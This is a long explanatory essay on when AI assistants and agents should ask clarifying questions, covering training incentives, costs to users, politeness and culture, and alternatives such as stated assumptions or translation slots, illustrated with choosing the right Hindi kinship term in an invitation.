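In the short tasks, information about the goal had lost most of its value by the time an agent was 30 percent of the way through. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually. In code repair, information about the goal helped a good deal even when it came late, but in office work it made no clear difference at any point. The researchers' advice to settle the goal within the first few steps therefore rests mainly on the short tasks, which covered only 18 combinations of task and model.

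A simpler reason to ask early is that it avoids wasted work. An agent organising a wedding, for example, should find out which relatives are coming before it orders the place cards. In the office tasks, when the information arrived near the end, about a fifth of the agent's earlier steps were ones a fully informed agent had not taken.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as often as GPT-5.2 but completed more of its office sessions (11 percent versus 3 percent). The researchers suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but note that their comparison can't separate this from other differences between the models.

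Two details count against that explanation. The simulated user supplied the missing information whenever a model asked, so a well-phrased question had little advantage over a poor one. GPT-5.2's questions were also more specific, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The missing information barely affected success in these tasks, so Claude was probably just better at them.

### Why training favours an answer

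Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare replies to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

If raters see only one reply from each version of the assistant, a question looks unhelpful. For the wedding request, they might compare a polished Hindi invitation with "What do you call him?" The raters don't know the uncle either, so they can't tell that *chacha* is wrong, and they never see the better invitation the question would have led to.

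Suppose raters give the invitation 0.9 and the question 0.3. If *chacha* is right 40 percent of the time and a wrong word makes the invitation worthless, the invitation is worth 0.4 to the user on average. If the question leads to the right word 95 percent of the time and having to answer it lowers the value by 0.1, the question is worth 0.85. Training on the raters' scores would teach the assistant to guess, although users would do better if it asked.

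According to Su and Cardie, Deng and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous requests unless prompted to. Shaikh and colleagues later studied such failures as gaps in grounding.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) links models' habit of answering instead of asking to their training. A model's conversational prior is its usual mix of ways to respond, such as answering directly, hedging with a long list of possibilities or asking a few questions. The researchers used a classifier on 600 real chatbot requests and found that more than 23 percent lacked something important. GPT-4 usually answered even these directly.

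They proposed two causes. Raters judge single replies, which hides the later benefit of a question. Raters are also not the users, so they may misjudge what a user wanted or prefer longer replies than the user would. Formally, training of this kind maximises the expected value of one reply,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{goal},\ \text{request},\ \text{reply})\big],$$

while the user cares about the value of the whole conversation:

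$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{goal},\ \text{request},\ \text{all replies and answers})\big].$$

Raters' preferences could plausibly explain why models rarely ask, but most of the evidence for this is indirect. A simple prompt can make models ask much more often, so they are able to ask, but that doesn't show that raters' preferences taught them not to. Models could also have picked up the habit of answering instead from their other training text.

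### Rewarding a question for the answer it leads to

One remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) developed an early version of this for language models. As *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes it, their method simulates the user's reply to each possible question and scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer. The model then learns to prefer questions that scored well. "Which side of the family is he on?" would score well if the reply led the model to correctly use *mama* in the invitation.

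The training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* maps out many possible conversations in advance. It rewards each question for the information it gets immediately and for the quality of the answers it makes possible later. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to 91 percent of the vaguest requests and 5 percent of complete ones. Training without the reward for later answers led to final answers that covered less of what the user wanted.

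The trained model had learned to ask about vague requests, but this carried over only partly to ambiguous factual questions. On AmbigQA, it asked about 16 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 1 percent before training. A Gemma model with the same training asked about 34 percent.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk that scores questions more directly. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The difference is the question's counterfactual information gain:

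$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with reply})-\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

If the user's reply raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. A reply that adds nothing has a gain of zero. In one example, a user wants a figure from a table covering two years. The user only repeats the request when asked "Could you provide more context?" but gives the year when asked "Which period are you asking about?", which leads to the right figure.

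Rewarding a model for the information its questions gain teaches it little if it never asks any, so CIGAsk also scores the choice of whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request without asking doesn't change this score, though the model still gets its usual reward for a correct answer.

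The table shows what each part contributed when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

| What the training rewarded | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
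| Correct final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Correct final answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model in the top row rarely asked questions, even though it was rewarded for the answer at the end of the conversation and could earn points by asking a helpful one. The usual account of why models don't ask doesn't fully explain this. The model started from a version that never asked, so it probably produced too few questions to learn from. Scoring whole conversations may therefore not be enough unless something also prompts the model to try asking.

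Even the full method often asks for clarification needlessly. Only about 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 typical questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions, seeking clarification on 5.6 and 9.4 percent of them.

Other training methods face the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues report that their CLEAT agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84 percent of cases overall. They also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ considerably in how accurately they decided when to ask.

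CIGAsk would be harder to apply to customs. Its information gain depends on what the frozen model has learned. If that model has never learned the word *tau*, the answer "he's my dad's elder brother" won't make *tau* much more likely in its predictions, and a useful question will get almost no reward. The method also needs a correct answer for each request, but a polite email can take many forms.

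The bonus depends on people labelling requests as ambiguous or clear. A labeller who speaks only English might mark "a message in Hindi to my uncle" as clear, and training would then penalise the model for asking which uncle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the labellers' judgements and may work unevenly for groups who phrase things differently. They trained only small models, and only in English, with a simulated user who knew what they wanted.

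### How far the results apply to customs

No study appears to have directly measured how often assistants ask about unstated customs. Pardasani and Singh's prompts about an unspecified "uncle" could have measured this, but their scoring didn't distinguish asking a question from making a mistake.

Models' general reluctance to ask probably extends to customs, since it appears in factual questions, programming and everyday requests, and in models from several developers. How often they would ask about customs is harder to predict. In AmbigQA, a model may already know several answers to the same question, which can alert it to the ambiguity. With customs, it first has to recognise that people do things differently, and Eriksson and colleagues found that models severely underestimate such differences. Agents also rarely asked about missing rules, so models may ask about customs even less often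 than about ambiguous facts.

Some customs may be easier to notice than others. Hindi has several words for "uncle", so a model writing in Hindi has to choose one, which could alert it that it doesn't know which kind of uncle is meant. Writing an English email to a Japanese supervisor doesn't force a similar choice. Noticing may not be enough either. Miao and colleagues found that models could work out a user's country and still use the wrong units.

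If developers do train models to ask about culture, the models could learn to ask questions that are easy to ask but rarely useful. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested clarifying questions for online research on a simulated user, who could answer a question about region only if the original request had depended on a place. Questions that asked only about the user's region got no usable answer 75 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model, yet they made up half of a Gemini model's questions. Real users could say where they live, but the answer often wouldn't help, such as when a model has to choose the right word for an uncle.

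## What questions cost the user, and how wording changes that

When developers make an assistant ask more often, its users also have to reply more often. The decision rule combines all the drawbacks of a question into one number, *c*. Users notice the effort of replying, but they may not realise that they check the assistant's answer less carefully afterwards, or that the assistant asks other people fewer questions.

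### Effort

Software companies let users clear up ambiguities long before language models existed. Logovista sold an English–Japanese translation program from 1992 until at least 2012. The program might have to choose among some 10³⁵ possible analyses of one English sentence. Wright (2026), in *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System*, recalls that the developers worked hard on tools that let users help with the choice by marking which words belonged together or picking among several Japanese words for an English one. Users rarely did either, and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation even when the result was imperfect.

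Wright was the main developer of the translation engine but gives no usage figures, and wrote the account about thirteen years after leaving the project. Using the tools also took more effort and skill than answering a clarifying question such as "What do you call him?", because users had to open them, work out what needed fixing, and mark the structure of a sentence. Still, the experience suggests that an assistant shouldn't count on users to fill in a settings page with their family's customs.

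For agents that work alone for long periods, *LHAW* lists three costs of asking. The user has to stop other work and think about the task, the agent has to wait for the reply, and too many questions may make the user doubt the agent. A language model then judged the questions that five models had asked during simulated office, programming and tool-use tasks. It looked for three signs of over-asking:

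- The agent repeated a question or asked something very similar.
- It asked for information that the instructions already contained.
- It asked at least three questions and gained too little from them.

The judge also marked questions about things the agent could have found out itself. In the wedding example, "Which language should I write in?" is unnecessary because the request says Hindi. "What do you call him?" is a good question in a chat window, but an assistant that can open the user's earlier messages to the same uncle should look there instead.

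By these criteria, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked anything, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Bad wording was more common. The judge found badly phrased questions in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's runs and 45 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, most often because the agent had combined several questions into one. A user who is asked "How is he related to you, when is the wedding, and how formal should I be?" may well answer only the last part.

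The same researchers tested whether a model would ask less if it thought the user's time was valuable. They added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs. The last column shows how much the answers raised the agent's average score for partial progress above the 39.3 percent it scored without any questions.

| What the note said about the user | Questions asked | Improvement in score |
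|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Without a note, the model asked 62 more questions than it did for the very busy user and scored 6.6 points higher. It asked the user who was waiting another 80 questions, which added only 2.3 points. Differences that small may be due to chance, but most of those 80 questions probably wasted the user's time. *LHAW* assigns no value to that time, so its results can't show when a real person would have wanted the model to stop asking.

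The note about the very busy user would also work badly for cultural conventions. Its instruction is to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, and a model could easily treat the choice of Hindi word for an uncle as minor. A better instruction would also let the model ask when a mistake could embarrass the user in front of someone else.

### Less checking afterwards

Even a question that takes little effort to answer can have a downside. In an online experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people used an assistant to make everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a group dinner. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

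Each participant worked through three decisions. Every decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was who would install it, the participant or someone else. The questions covered only preferences. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, the assistant might follow a participant's preference to install the lock themselves but choose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

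| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, recommendations with a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

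All of these differences were statistically significant. The effect on acceptance was 0.38 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium, and the effect on review time was 0.54, usually considered medium.

Some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit, because people who answered questions got recommendations that fitted their preferences, while the others got options picked at random. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19 to 11 percent. Differences in taste also complicate the figures for recommendations with a mistake, because someone who was asked no questions could reject one for reasons of taste without noticing the mistake. A stricter measure, the share of participants who described the mistake in writing, fell from 38 to 30 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

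The clearest sign of reduced care appears among participants who answered questions. When a question had covered the part of the decision containing the mistake, they accepted the recommendation 60 percent of the time and described the mistake 23 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent and 37 percent when no question had covered that part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may regard a point they have discussed as settled, or may skim a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

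Participants hardly noticed these effects. Only 17 percent felt that answering the questions took extra effort, and participants trusted the assistant about as much as the other group did. So two relevant questions didn't cause the loss of trust that *LHAW* warns about, but users' ratings would not have shown that they were accepting more mistakes.

A user who has just explained that the uncle is their father's elder brother may therefore be especially unlikely to check whether the invitation says *tau*. If they can't read Hindi, they also have no list of requirements to compare it with. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system itself check more carefully the parts of an answer it asked about.

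### Who has to answer

An assistant that asks only when it is unsure will question some groups more than others. Suppose an American and a Korean each ask for a note to a senior colleague. If the assistant follows American conventions by default, the American may get the note at once, while the Korean first has to explain how people address each other at work. The Korean pays the same subscription but does more work for the same result. If this happens with every request, the questions also remind the Korean user that the product was built with someone else in mind.

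However, the same people also bear most of the mistakes an assistant makes when it guesses without asking. Suppose each group sends 100 messages, and the assistant guesses correctly 95 percent of the time for people from the default culture and 70 percent of the time for everyone else. Dealing with a mistake takes five minutes, and answering a question takes 20 seconds. If the assistant never asks, the first group spends 25 minutes dealing with mistakes and the second spends 150. If it questions only the second group, and the answers prevent every mistake, that group spends about 33 minutes answering, which is slightly more than the first group spends but far less than before. Questioning the first group as well would raise its total from 25 to 33 minutes without helping anyone.

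The result changes if the model can't use the answers. If questions prevented only half the mistakes, the second group would spend 33 minutes answering and another 75 dealing with mistakes. This is a realistic worry because even the best model in Pardasani and Singh's kinship test often wrote the wrong term when the prompt stated the relationship. It is also hard to justify asking users for knowledge found in any etiquette guide, since the developer can supply it once instead of having users supply it repeatedly.

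The reason for asking also matters. An assistant that asks about family customs because the user has an Indian name singles that person out on weak evidence. If it asks everyone who wants a Hindi message to an uncle, users named Emily and Priya get the same question, and both can see that the task prompted the question.

### Questions and face

People can also find a question rude or intrusive. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness is the best-known explanation of why. According to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, their 1987 book traces politeness in every society to "face", a term they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is roughly the public self-image that people try to protect, as in "losing face".

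Politeness theory distinguishes positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, from negative face, the wish to be free from other people's demands. An act that may damage either is called face-threatening. A direct request threatens negative face even if the other person is free to refuse. This is because refusing a request is harder than not doing something nobody mentioned, according to a page on politeness from Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

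"Is he your mother's brother?" asks very little of the user. "What is your culture?" could do more harm, because it may suggest to users that they seem foreign. "You didn't say which uncle" sounds like a complaint about the request. An assistant can avoid this by giving the reason first: "Hindi has different words for different uncles." This attributes the difficulty to the language and shows the user why the question matters.

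Brown and Levinson's theory describes how people treat one another, and it may apply only weakly to software, which users can ignore without offending anyone. Zheng and colleagues' participants didn't mind the questions they were asked, but those were about locks and hotels, not relatives. Other scholars dispute whether the theory holds in all cultures, so it can't predict which users will find a question rude.

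Andrea Donderi made a similar point in a 2007 website comment, the source of the popular distinction between "ask" and "guess" cultures. Mother Jones' *Askers vs Guessers* (2010) reproduces the comment. A man and his wife were annoyed that someone had asked to stay in their apartment for a few days, and were struggling to refuse politely. Donderi explained that in some families people may ask for anything, as long as they accept that the answer may be no. In others, people avoid putting a request into words unless shared expectations make them fairly sure of a yes.

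Many readers evidently recognised themselves in the description. In the online discussion *Ask and Guess*, one commenter describes growing up among guessers, attending a technical university full of askers and taking years to accept that the two styles don't mix. The commenter now often takes the asker's approach and asks people which rules they are using.

The evidence for the distinction consists of stories like these. No study appears to have tested whether people fall into two such groups, let alone which countries belong to which. The distinction also concerns asking for favours, whereas an assistant that asks about an uncle is doing the user a favour. At most, it suggests that some users will reply "whatever you think is best" because they are used to others working out what they want. An assistant has no good way to identify these users in advance and should not try to infer it from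 their nationality.

### When a direct question defeats the purpose

Some offers work only if nobody asks whether they are sincere. In *Ostensible Invitations*, Isaacs and Clark (1990) studied invitations that both sides understand as a polite pretence. In one case, Ross cancelled an evening of studying with Cathy, whom he was dating, to go out with his male friends. He asked whether she wanted to come along, and she declined. Both knew he didn't expect her to accept.

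If Cathy had asked "Do you really mean it?", Ross could not have answered honestly. "Yes" would have been false because he didn't want her there that night, and "No" would have been false because he enjoyed her company and would have wanted her to come in other circumstances. The invitation let him show this, and let her show that she wasn't offended, without the discussion that a direct question would have forced. *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* adds that people sometimes choose not to know something that affects their own interests, which is another reason not to ask such a question.

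People can usually tell from other signs whether an invitation is sincere. Isaacs and Clark compared 72 insincere invitations with 72 genuine ones. In 44 percent of the insincere cases, but only 7 percent of the genuine ones, the guest was unlikely to be able or willing to come, or the inviter couldn't provide what was offered. The guest had hinted at or requested the invitation in 75 percent of the insincere cases and 19 percent of the genuine ones. Insincere inviters also tended to be vague about the arrangements and not to insist. The percentages are rough because nearly all the examples came from students' memories. However, Link and Kreuz (2005), in *The comprehension of ostensible speech acts*, later found that readers could tell sincere and insincere versions apart in written conversations.

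The signs of a sincere invitation vary between languages. *Invitations*, a guide covering English and Persian from CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, explains that people may repeat an invitation several times to protect both sides' face, whether or not they mean it. It adds that the expected pattern depends on the language. An American who takes a second or third invitation as proof of sincerity could therefore misread an Iranian host who is practising taarof.

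Suppose a user writes, "A colleague in Tehran invited me to dinner. Should I accept?" The assistant can ask the user about the invitation without affecting the colleague, who never sees the question. But "Did she mean it?" is a poor question, since that is what the user wants to know. "Did she suggest a day?" is better because the user can answer it from what the colleague said.

This works only if the exchange is private. An assistant that can send messages might write to the colleague to confirm that the invitation is real. A draft reply that asks "Are you sure?" in earnest would also put her in the same position as Ross. In a group chat, even a question to the user could be embarrassing.

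A question can be awkward even when asked in private. If someone wants a message inviting a former colleague to lunch, the assistant may need to know whether the invitation is serious. If it isn't, asking "Do you actually want him to come?" makes the user admit to a polite pretence. The assistant can instead ask "Should I suggest a date?" and learn how to write the message without making the user explain why.

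### How clinicians ask about culture

Clinicians have several decades of experience with asking patients about their customs instead of inferring them from a patient's group. For a long time, training in "cultural competence" taught clinicians about the beliefs of particular groups. An alternative called cultural humility dates from 1998. *Addressing culture within healthcare settings* says that under this approach, clinicians should keep learning and examining their own assumptions, challenge imbalances of power, and hold institutions accountable. *Cultural Humility*, a proposal for training health professionals, quotes the aim of being humble enough "to assess anew the cultural dimensions of the experiences of each patient." A clinician who has treated many Vietnamese patients would still ask the next one what they think is wrong and what help they want.

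This principle is appealing, but there is little evidence about its effects. *Becoming the student of the patient*, an article about teaching it to medical students, acknowledges a lack of data on whether patients benefit.

Researchers have tested a more specific tool, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association included in its diagnostic manual, DSM-5. The core version has 16 questions. *Culture hidden in plain sight* describes its four topics: how the patient defines the problem, what they think causes it and who supports them, how they have coped so far, and what help they want now. Most of the interview is therefore about the patient's own situation, not a group's customs. It supplements the usual diagnostic tools, as *Patients’ and clinicians’ experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* points out.

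*Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a field trial of an earlier version of the interview with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries. Both groups generally found the interview practical, acceptable and useful, but these opinions don't show that anyone received better care. A randomised trial in the United States gives stronger evidence. Spanish-speaking families with young children attended more sessions and had better treatment outcomes if their clinician had used the interview. They also felt that the clinician understood them better.

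*Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice from implementing the DSM-5 cultural formulation interview* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial at psychiatric clinics in Stockholm. The trial compared the diagnoses of 122 patients who had only the usual assessment with those of 134 who also had the cultural formulation interview.

| Diagnosis after the assessment | With the interview | Usual assessment |
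|---|---|---|
| Depression, all patients | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Depression, native Swedish speakers | 28.0% | 32.4% |
| Depression, other patients | 42.1% | 26.1% |
| More than one disorder, native Swedish speakers | 11.4% | 29.4% |
| More than one disorder, other patients | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| No definite diagnosis yet, all patients | 26.9% | 23.8% |

The researchers think the interview may help clinicians recognise depression in patients whose first language isn't Swedish. The numbers fit that idea, but the difference could be due to chance. Only the drop in multiple diagnoses among native speakers was statistically significant, and it was one of twelve comparisons. Nobody could check which diagnoses were correct, so a higher rate of depression diagnoses might mean fewer missed cases or more false ones. The results also cover only the 256 of 801 randomised people who took part and gave consent.

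Clinicians don't always use the interview even when their employer supports it. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) describes a large Dutch mental health organisation that provided an online course, trained coaches for its teams and built the questions into its intake form. Clinicians used the questions in 13.2 percent of intakes.

An AI assistant can't put a 16-question interview to someone who wants two sentences of Hindi, but two points about the interview may carry over. Svamo and colleagues report that some Swedish patients found the abstract questions about identity and background hard to understand, especially if their Swedish was limited. Research on native speakers also led to a recommendation to reword the questions about cultural identity, so "What is your culture?" may be difficult even for people in the majority. The interview is also meant for every patient,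 although most studies have focused on minorities. If clinicians do use it with everyone, no patient has to wonder why they were singled out.

### Three ways to ask about the uncle

No study seems to have compared wordings for questions about customs, so the comparison below is based on what the user's reply to each wording would let the assistant write.

| Question | Likely reply | What the reply settles |
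|---|---|---|
| "What is your culture?" | "Indian" | Nothing about the uncle |
| "Is he your father's or your mother's brother?" | "My father's" | The side of the family, but not whether he is *tau* or *chacha* |
| "What do you call him?" | "*Tau-ji*" or "Uncle Raj" | The family's own word, if they use one in Hindi |

"What is your culture?" is a question about the user, but the missing fact is about the uncle. Knowing that the user is from Delhi wouldn't identify which kind of uncle he is, because people there have all five. A model may choose this question because it sounds respectful and could be asked about any request. It is also the most personal of the three, and someone with a Punjabi mother and an Irish father might need a paragraph to answer it. The reply could even make the invitation worse, since Chang and colleagues found that naming a culture led a model to write stereotyped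 metaphors.

"Is he your father's or your mother's brother?" takes a second to answer and requires no Hindi. The user reveals only one fact about the family. If the user says "my mother's", the assistant can write *mama*. If all five Hindi words were equally likely, the assistant's best guess would be right 20 percent of the time without the question and 60 percent of the time after it. The assistant would still not know whether a father's brother is older or younger than the father, and the question leaves out aunts' husbands. A user whose uncle is an aunt's husband may pick the closer option, and the assistant would then confidently use the wrong word.

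The assistant can fix most of this by offering better options, such as "Is he your father's elder brother, your father's younger brother, your mother's brother, or an aunt's husband?" Its best guess would then be right 80 percent of the time, and it could confuse only the two kinds of aunt's husband. The question is longer, and the assistant has to know Hindi's distinctions to write it, but the user still gives one short answer.

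"What do you call him?" is the shortest wording and gets the family's own word, even if no list of options would include it. But users who speak English with their uncle will answer "Uncle Raj", and others may not know how to spell the word. *LHAW*'s judge treated a question as badly worded if it was too vague to get a specific answer, which is more likely with the open question, or if it offered fixed choices when the agent needed a detailed answer, which is more likely with the list.

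The assistant can ask for either the kinship term or the relationship: "Hindi has different words for different uncles. What do you call him? If you're not sure, how is he related to you, for example 'my father's elder brother'?" The user has to answer only one of the two questions, and the example shows how much detail to give. Someone inviting a fiancé's uncle may not be able to answer either, but they can pass the question on to the fiancé.

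## Stated assumptions, alternatives and developers' rules

An assistant can write the invitation without asking about the uncle and make it easy to correct. The simplest way is to add a note stating the assumption. The Hindi here is in Latin letters, and the ending *-ji* adds respect.

> *Chacha-ji, namaste. Meri shaadi mein zaroor aaiyega. Aapke aane se mujhe bahut khushi hogi.*
>
> ("Hello, Uncle. Please do come to my wedding. Having you there will make me very happy.")
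>
> *Chacha-ji* means your father's younger brother. The word is *tau-ji* if he is your father's elder brother, or *mama-ji* if he is your mother's brother.

A user who can't read Hindi can still check this note because it is about their own family, but they couldn't check one such as "This uses a respectful kinship term." In the worked example for the decision rule, if the note raised the share of wrong words this user notices from 10 to 80 percent, the average loss from guessing *chacha* would fall from 1.092 to 0.336 times the invitation's value. Asking a question would then be worthwhile only if it were much less trouble.

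The note doesn't help when the user doesn't know the missing fact. Someone inviting a fiancé's uncle may not know whether he is the mother's or the father's brother, and a new employee can't confirm the assumption in "I assumed your department uses *-san*." Users may also copy the Hindi message without reading what follows, so the note is safer above it than below.

A note stating the assumption comes too late if an agent has already sent the invitation, so the agent could show the user the draft and the assumption first. This interrupts the user about as much as a question does, but they can approve a correct guess with one word. While it waits, the agent can work on the parts of the wedding that don't depend on the uncle.

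Any message rests on many assumptions. This one also depends on the user speaking respectfully to the uncle and not needing to mention his wife. A full list would make the assumption most likely to be wrong harder to notice, so the assistant has to pick the one or two that matter and state those.

### Several versions to choose from

When only one word is in doubt, the assistant can list the options.

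> *[Greeting], namaste. Meri shaadi mein zaroor aaiyega. Aapke aane se mujhe bahut khushi hogi.*
>
> Choose the greeting that fits:
>
> - *Tau-ji*: your father's elder brother
> - *Chacha-ji*: your father's younger brother
> - *Mama-ji*: your mother's brother
> - *Phupha-ji*: the husband of your father's sister
> - *Mausa-ji*: the husband of your mother's sister

The rest of the message is the same for all five men. The user doesn't have to reply or know any Hindi. The list includes the aunts' husbands, whom the shorter note left out.

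Each added choice multiplies the number of versions. If the assistant also offered a formal and a warm version, and separate versions for the uncle alone and for him and his wife, there would be 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 invitations. It would be better for the assistant to choose the tone itself and list only the greetings. A list can also lack the right answer, such as a family nickname, and an agent that has to send one message can't send a list.

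A list of alternatives would be close to useless to the taxi passenger in Iran. The passenger is asking whether the driver means his offer of a free ride, and "Accept if he means it, insist on paying if he doesn't" doesn't answer that.

### How translation software generates alternatives

Translation software has the same problem with gender. English doesn't show whether a secretary is a man or a woman, but Spanish usually has to. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Apple for offering every valid version. For the paper's example, "The secretary was angry with the boss," earlier systems could offer two translations, one with both people male and one with both female. Apple's method also offers the two translations in which one is male and the other female.

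A sentence with *n* people of unstated gender has 2ⁿ versions, so three people already give eight. The software avoids writing them all out. It writes one sentence with slots:

> (El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

It also links each slot to a person. The first two slots belong to the secretary and the third to the boss. If the user picks a female secretary, the word for "angry" also becomes feminine, while the boss's gender stays the same. Without the links, the software could produce a female secretary with a masculine adjective.

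Ordinary translation data contains only one version of each sentence, so the researchers built a pipeline to add the slots:

1. A model marks the people whose gender the English sentence leaves open.
2. Another model rewrites the existing translation twice, once with all of those people male and once with all of them female.
3. The software compares the two rewrites and makes a slot wherever they differ.
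4. A further model links each slot to a person.

Garg and colleagues ran their whole training set through this pipeline and trained a translation model on the output. That model produces the slots and links by itself, with no extra computation when someone uses it.

The tests used sentences that needed alternatives and sentences where the context settled the gender, such as "She is a boss." The first column of figures reflects needless alternatives, and the second reflects guesses about gender made without offering alternatives.

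| English into | Sentences given alternatives that needed them | Sentences needing alternatives that got them | Slots linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% |

The model avoided both kinds of error fairly well, at least for gender. The Italian result is striking because the researchers had no Italian examples marked by gender to train the model on.

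The words in the slots matched the reference translations less often, about 62 percent of the time in Spanish and 38 percent in Russian. Some mismatches are probably harmless, since the model was writing its own translation and could choose different wording. When the pipeline started from a finished translation, about 88 percent of its Spanish slots and 87 percent of its Russian ones matched.

An ordinary model trained on the same text strongly favoured masculine forms. Its masculine and feminine scores differed by 5.3 to 12.5 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The new model cut the gap to 0.8 to 3.2 points, and its general translation quality fell by at most 0.7 points.

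Other systems still guess a person's gender when they translate. "I am happy", for example, has to become *contento* for a man or *contenta* for a woman in Italian. In March 2026, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti reported in *ConGA* that two models, mBART and TowerInstruct-7B, systematically overused masculine forms when translating English into Italian. Both are much weaker than the leading assistants, so the result is only weak evidence about those assistants.

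None of this research measured whether people choose the right version when they see several. No user studies seem to compare alternatives or stated assumptions with clarifying questions. The nearest evidence is the REVOIR test, where lists of answers scored higher than questions, though the scoring ignored length.

### From gender to kinship and formality

Apple's method would probably extend to kinship. A Hindi slot would hold five words for "uncle", where a Spanish slot holds two forms. If the message also mentioned the uncle's wife, the links between slots would matter, because each word for "uncle" has a matching word for his wife: *tau* and *tai*, *chacha* and *chachi*, *mama* and *mami*, *phupha* and *bua*, *mausa* and *mausi*. Linking the slots would show the user five couples instead of 25 combinations, 20 of them mismatched.

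The training data is the harder part. Apple's system learned to recognise unstated gender from about 12,000 sentences labelled for it. A kinship version would need sentences labelled for side of the family and relative age, and it would have to learn that "my dad's little brother" already specifies both. It would still miss variations in dialect and family habits.

Formality is more difficult than gender. Garg and colleagues require their versions to differ only in gender, because a feminine translation that was also less formal could introduce its own bias. A system for formality would have to drop that rule. Linked slots might still work in Bangla, where the verb changes along with the pronoun. But making an email respectful enough for a Japanese supervisor can require a new opening, a softer refusal and another apology, which software can't produce by swapping words in a casual draft.

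Software can instead let the user choose a level of formality before it writes anything. DeepL's translator has offered this choice for several languages, including German and Japanese. The setting helps only users who know what the supervisor expects.

### Wording that avoids the choice

An assistant can also leave out the word for "uncle".

> *Namaste! Meri shaadi mein zaroor aaiyega. Aapke aane se mujhe bahut khushi hogi.*

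This also avoids having to choose the speaker's gender. "I will be happy" would be *khush hounga* from a man and *khush houngi* from a woman, but *mujhe khushi hogi*, roughly "there will be happiness to me", is the same for both. An assistant that knows such constructions can avoid the choice without raising it with the user.

But the message still expresses a level of respect. *Aaiyega* is the respectful way to say "come", and no Hindi form of the verb suits both an elder and a small child. Bangla writers face the same choice, because a verb addressed to the reader has to match *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*.

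Leaving out a title or honorific can also be rude. An older relative may expect his title in a greeting, and a message without it could seem cold. An email that omits the Japanese supervisor's name avoids the choice between a job title and *-san*, but the supervisor may well notice the omission. Neutral wording works best in a message to a group, where nobody expects their own title.

The taxi passenger's problem is easier to solve, because the reply "That's very kind, but please let me pay" is polite whether the driver is practising taarof or sincerely offering a free ride.

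### Remembering the answer

If the user has answered the question before, an assistant with memory doesn't have to ask again. It could write the invitation with *chacha-ji* and add a note.

> You told me in May that you call Raj, your father's younger brother, *chacha-ji*, so I used it here. If this is for a different uncle, how is he related to you?

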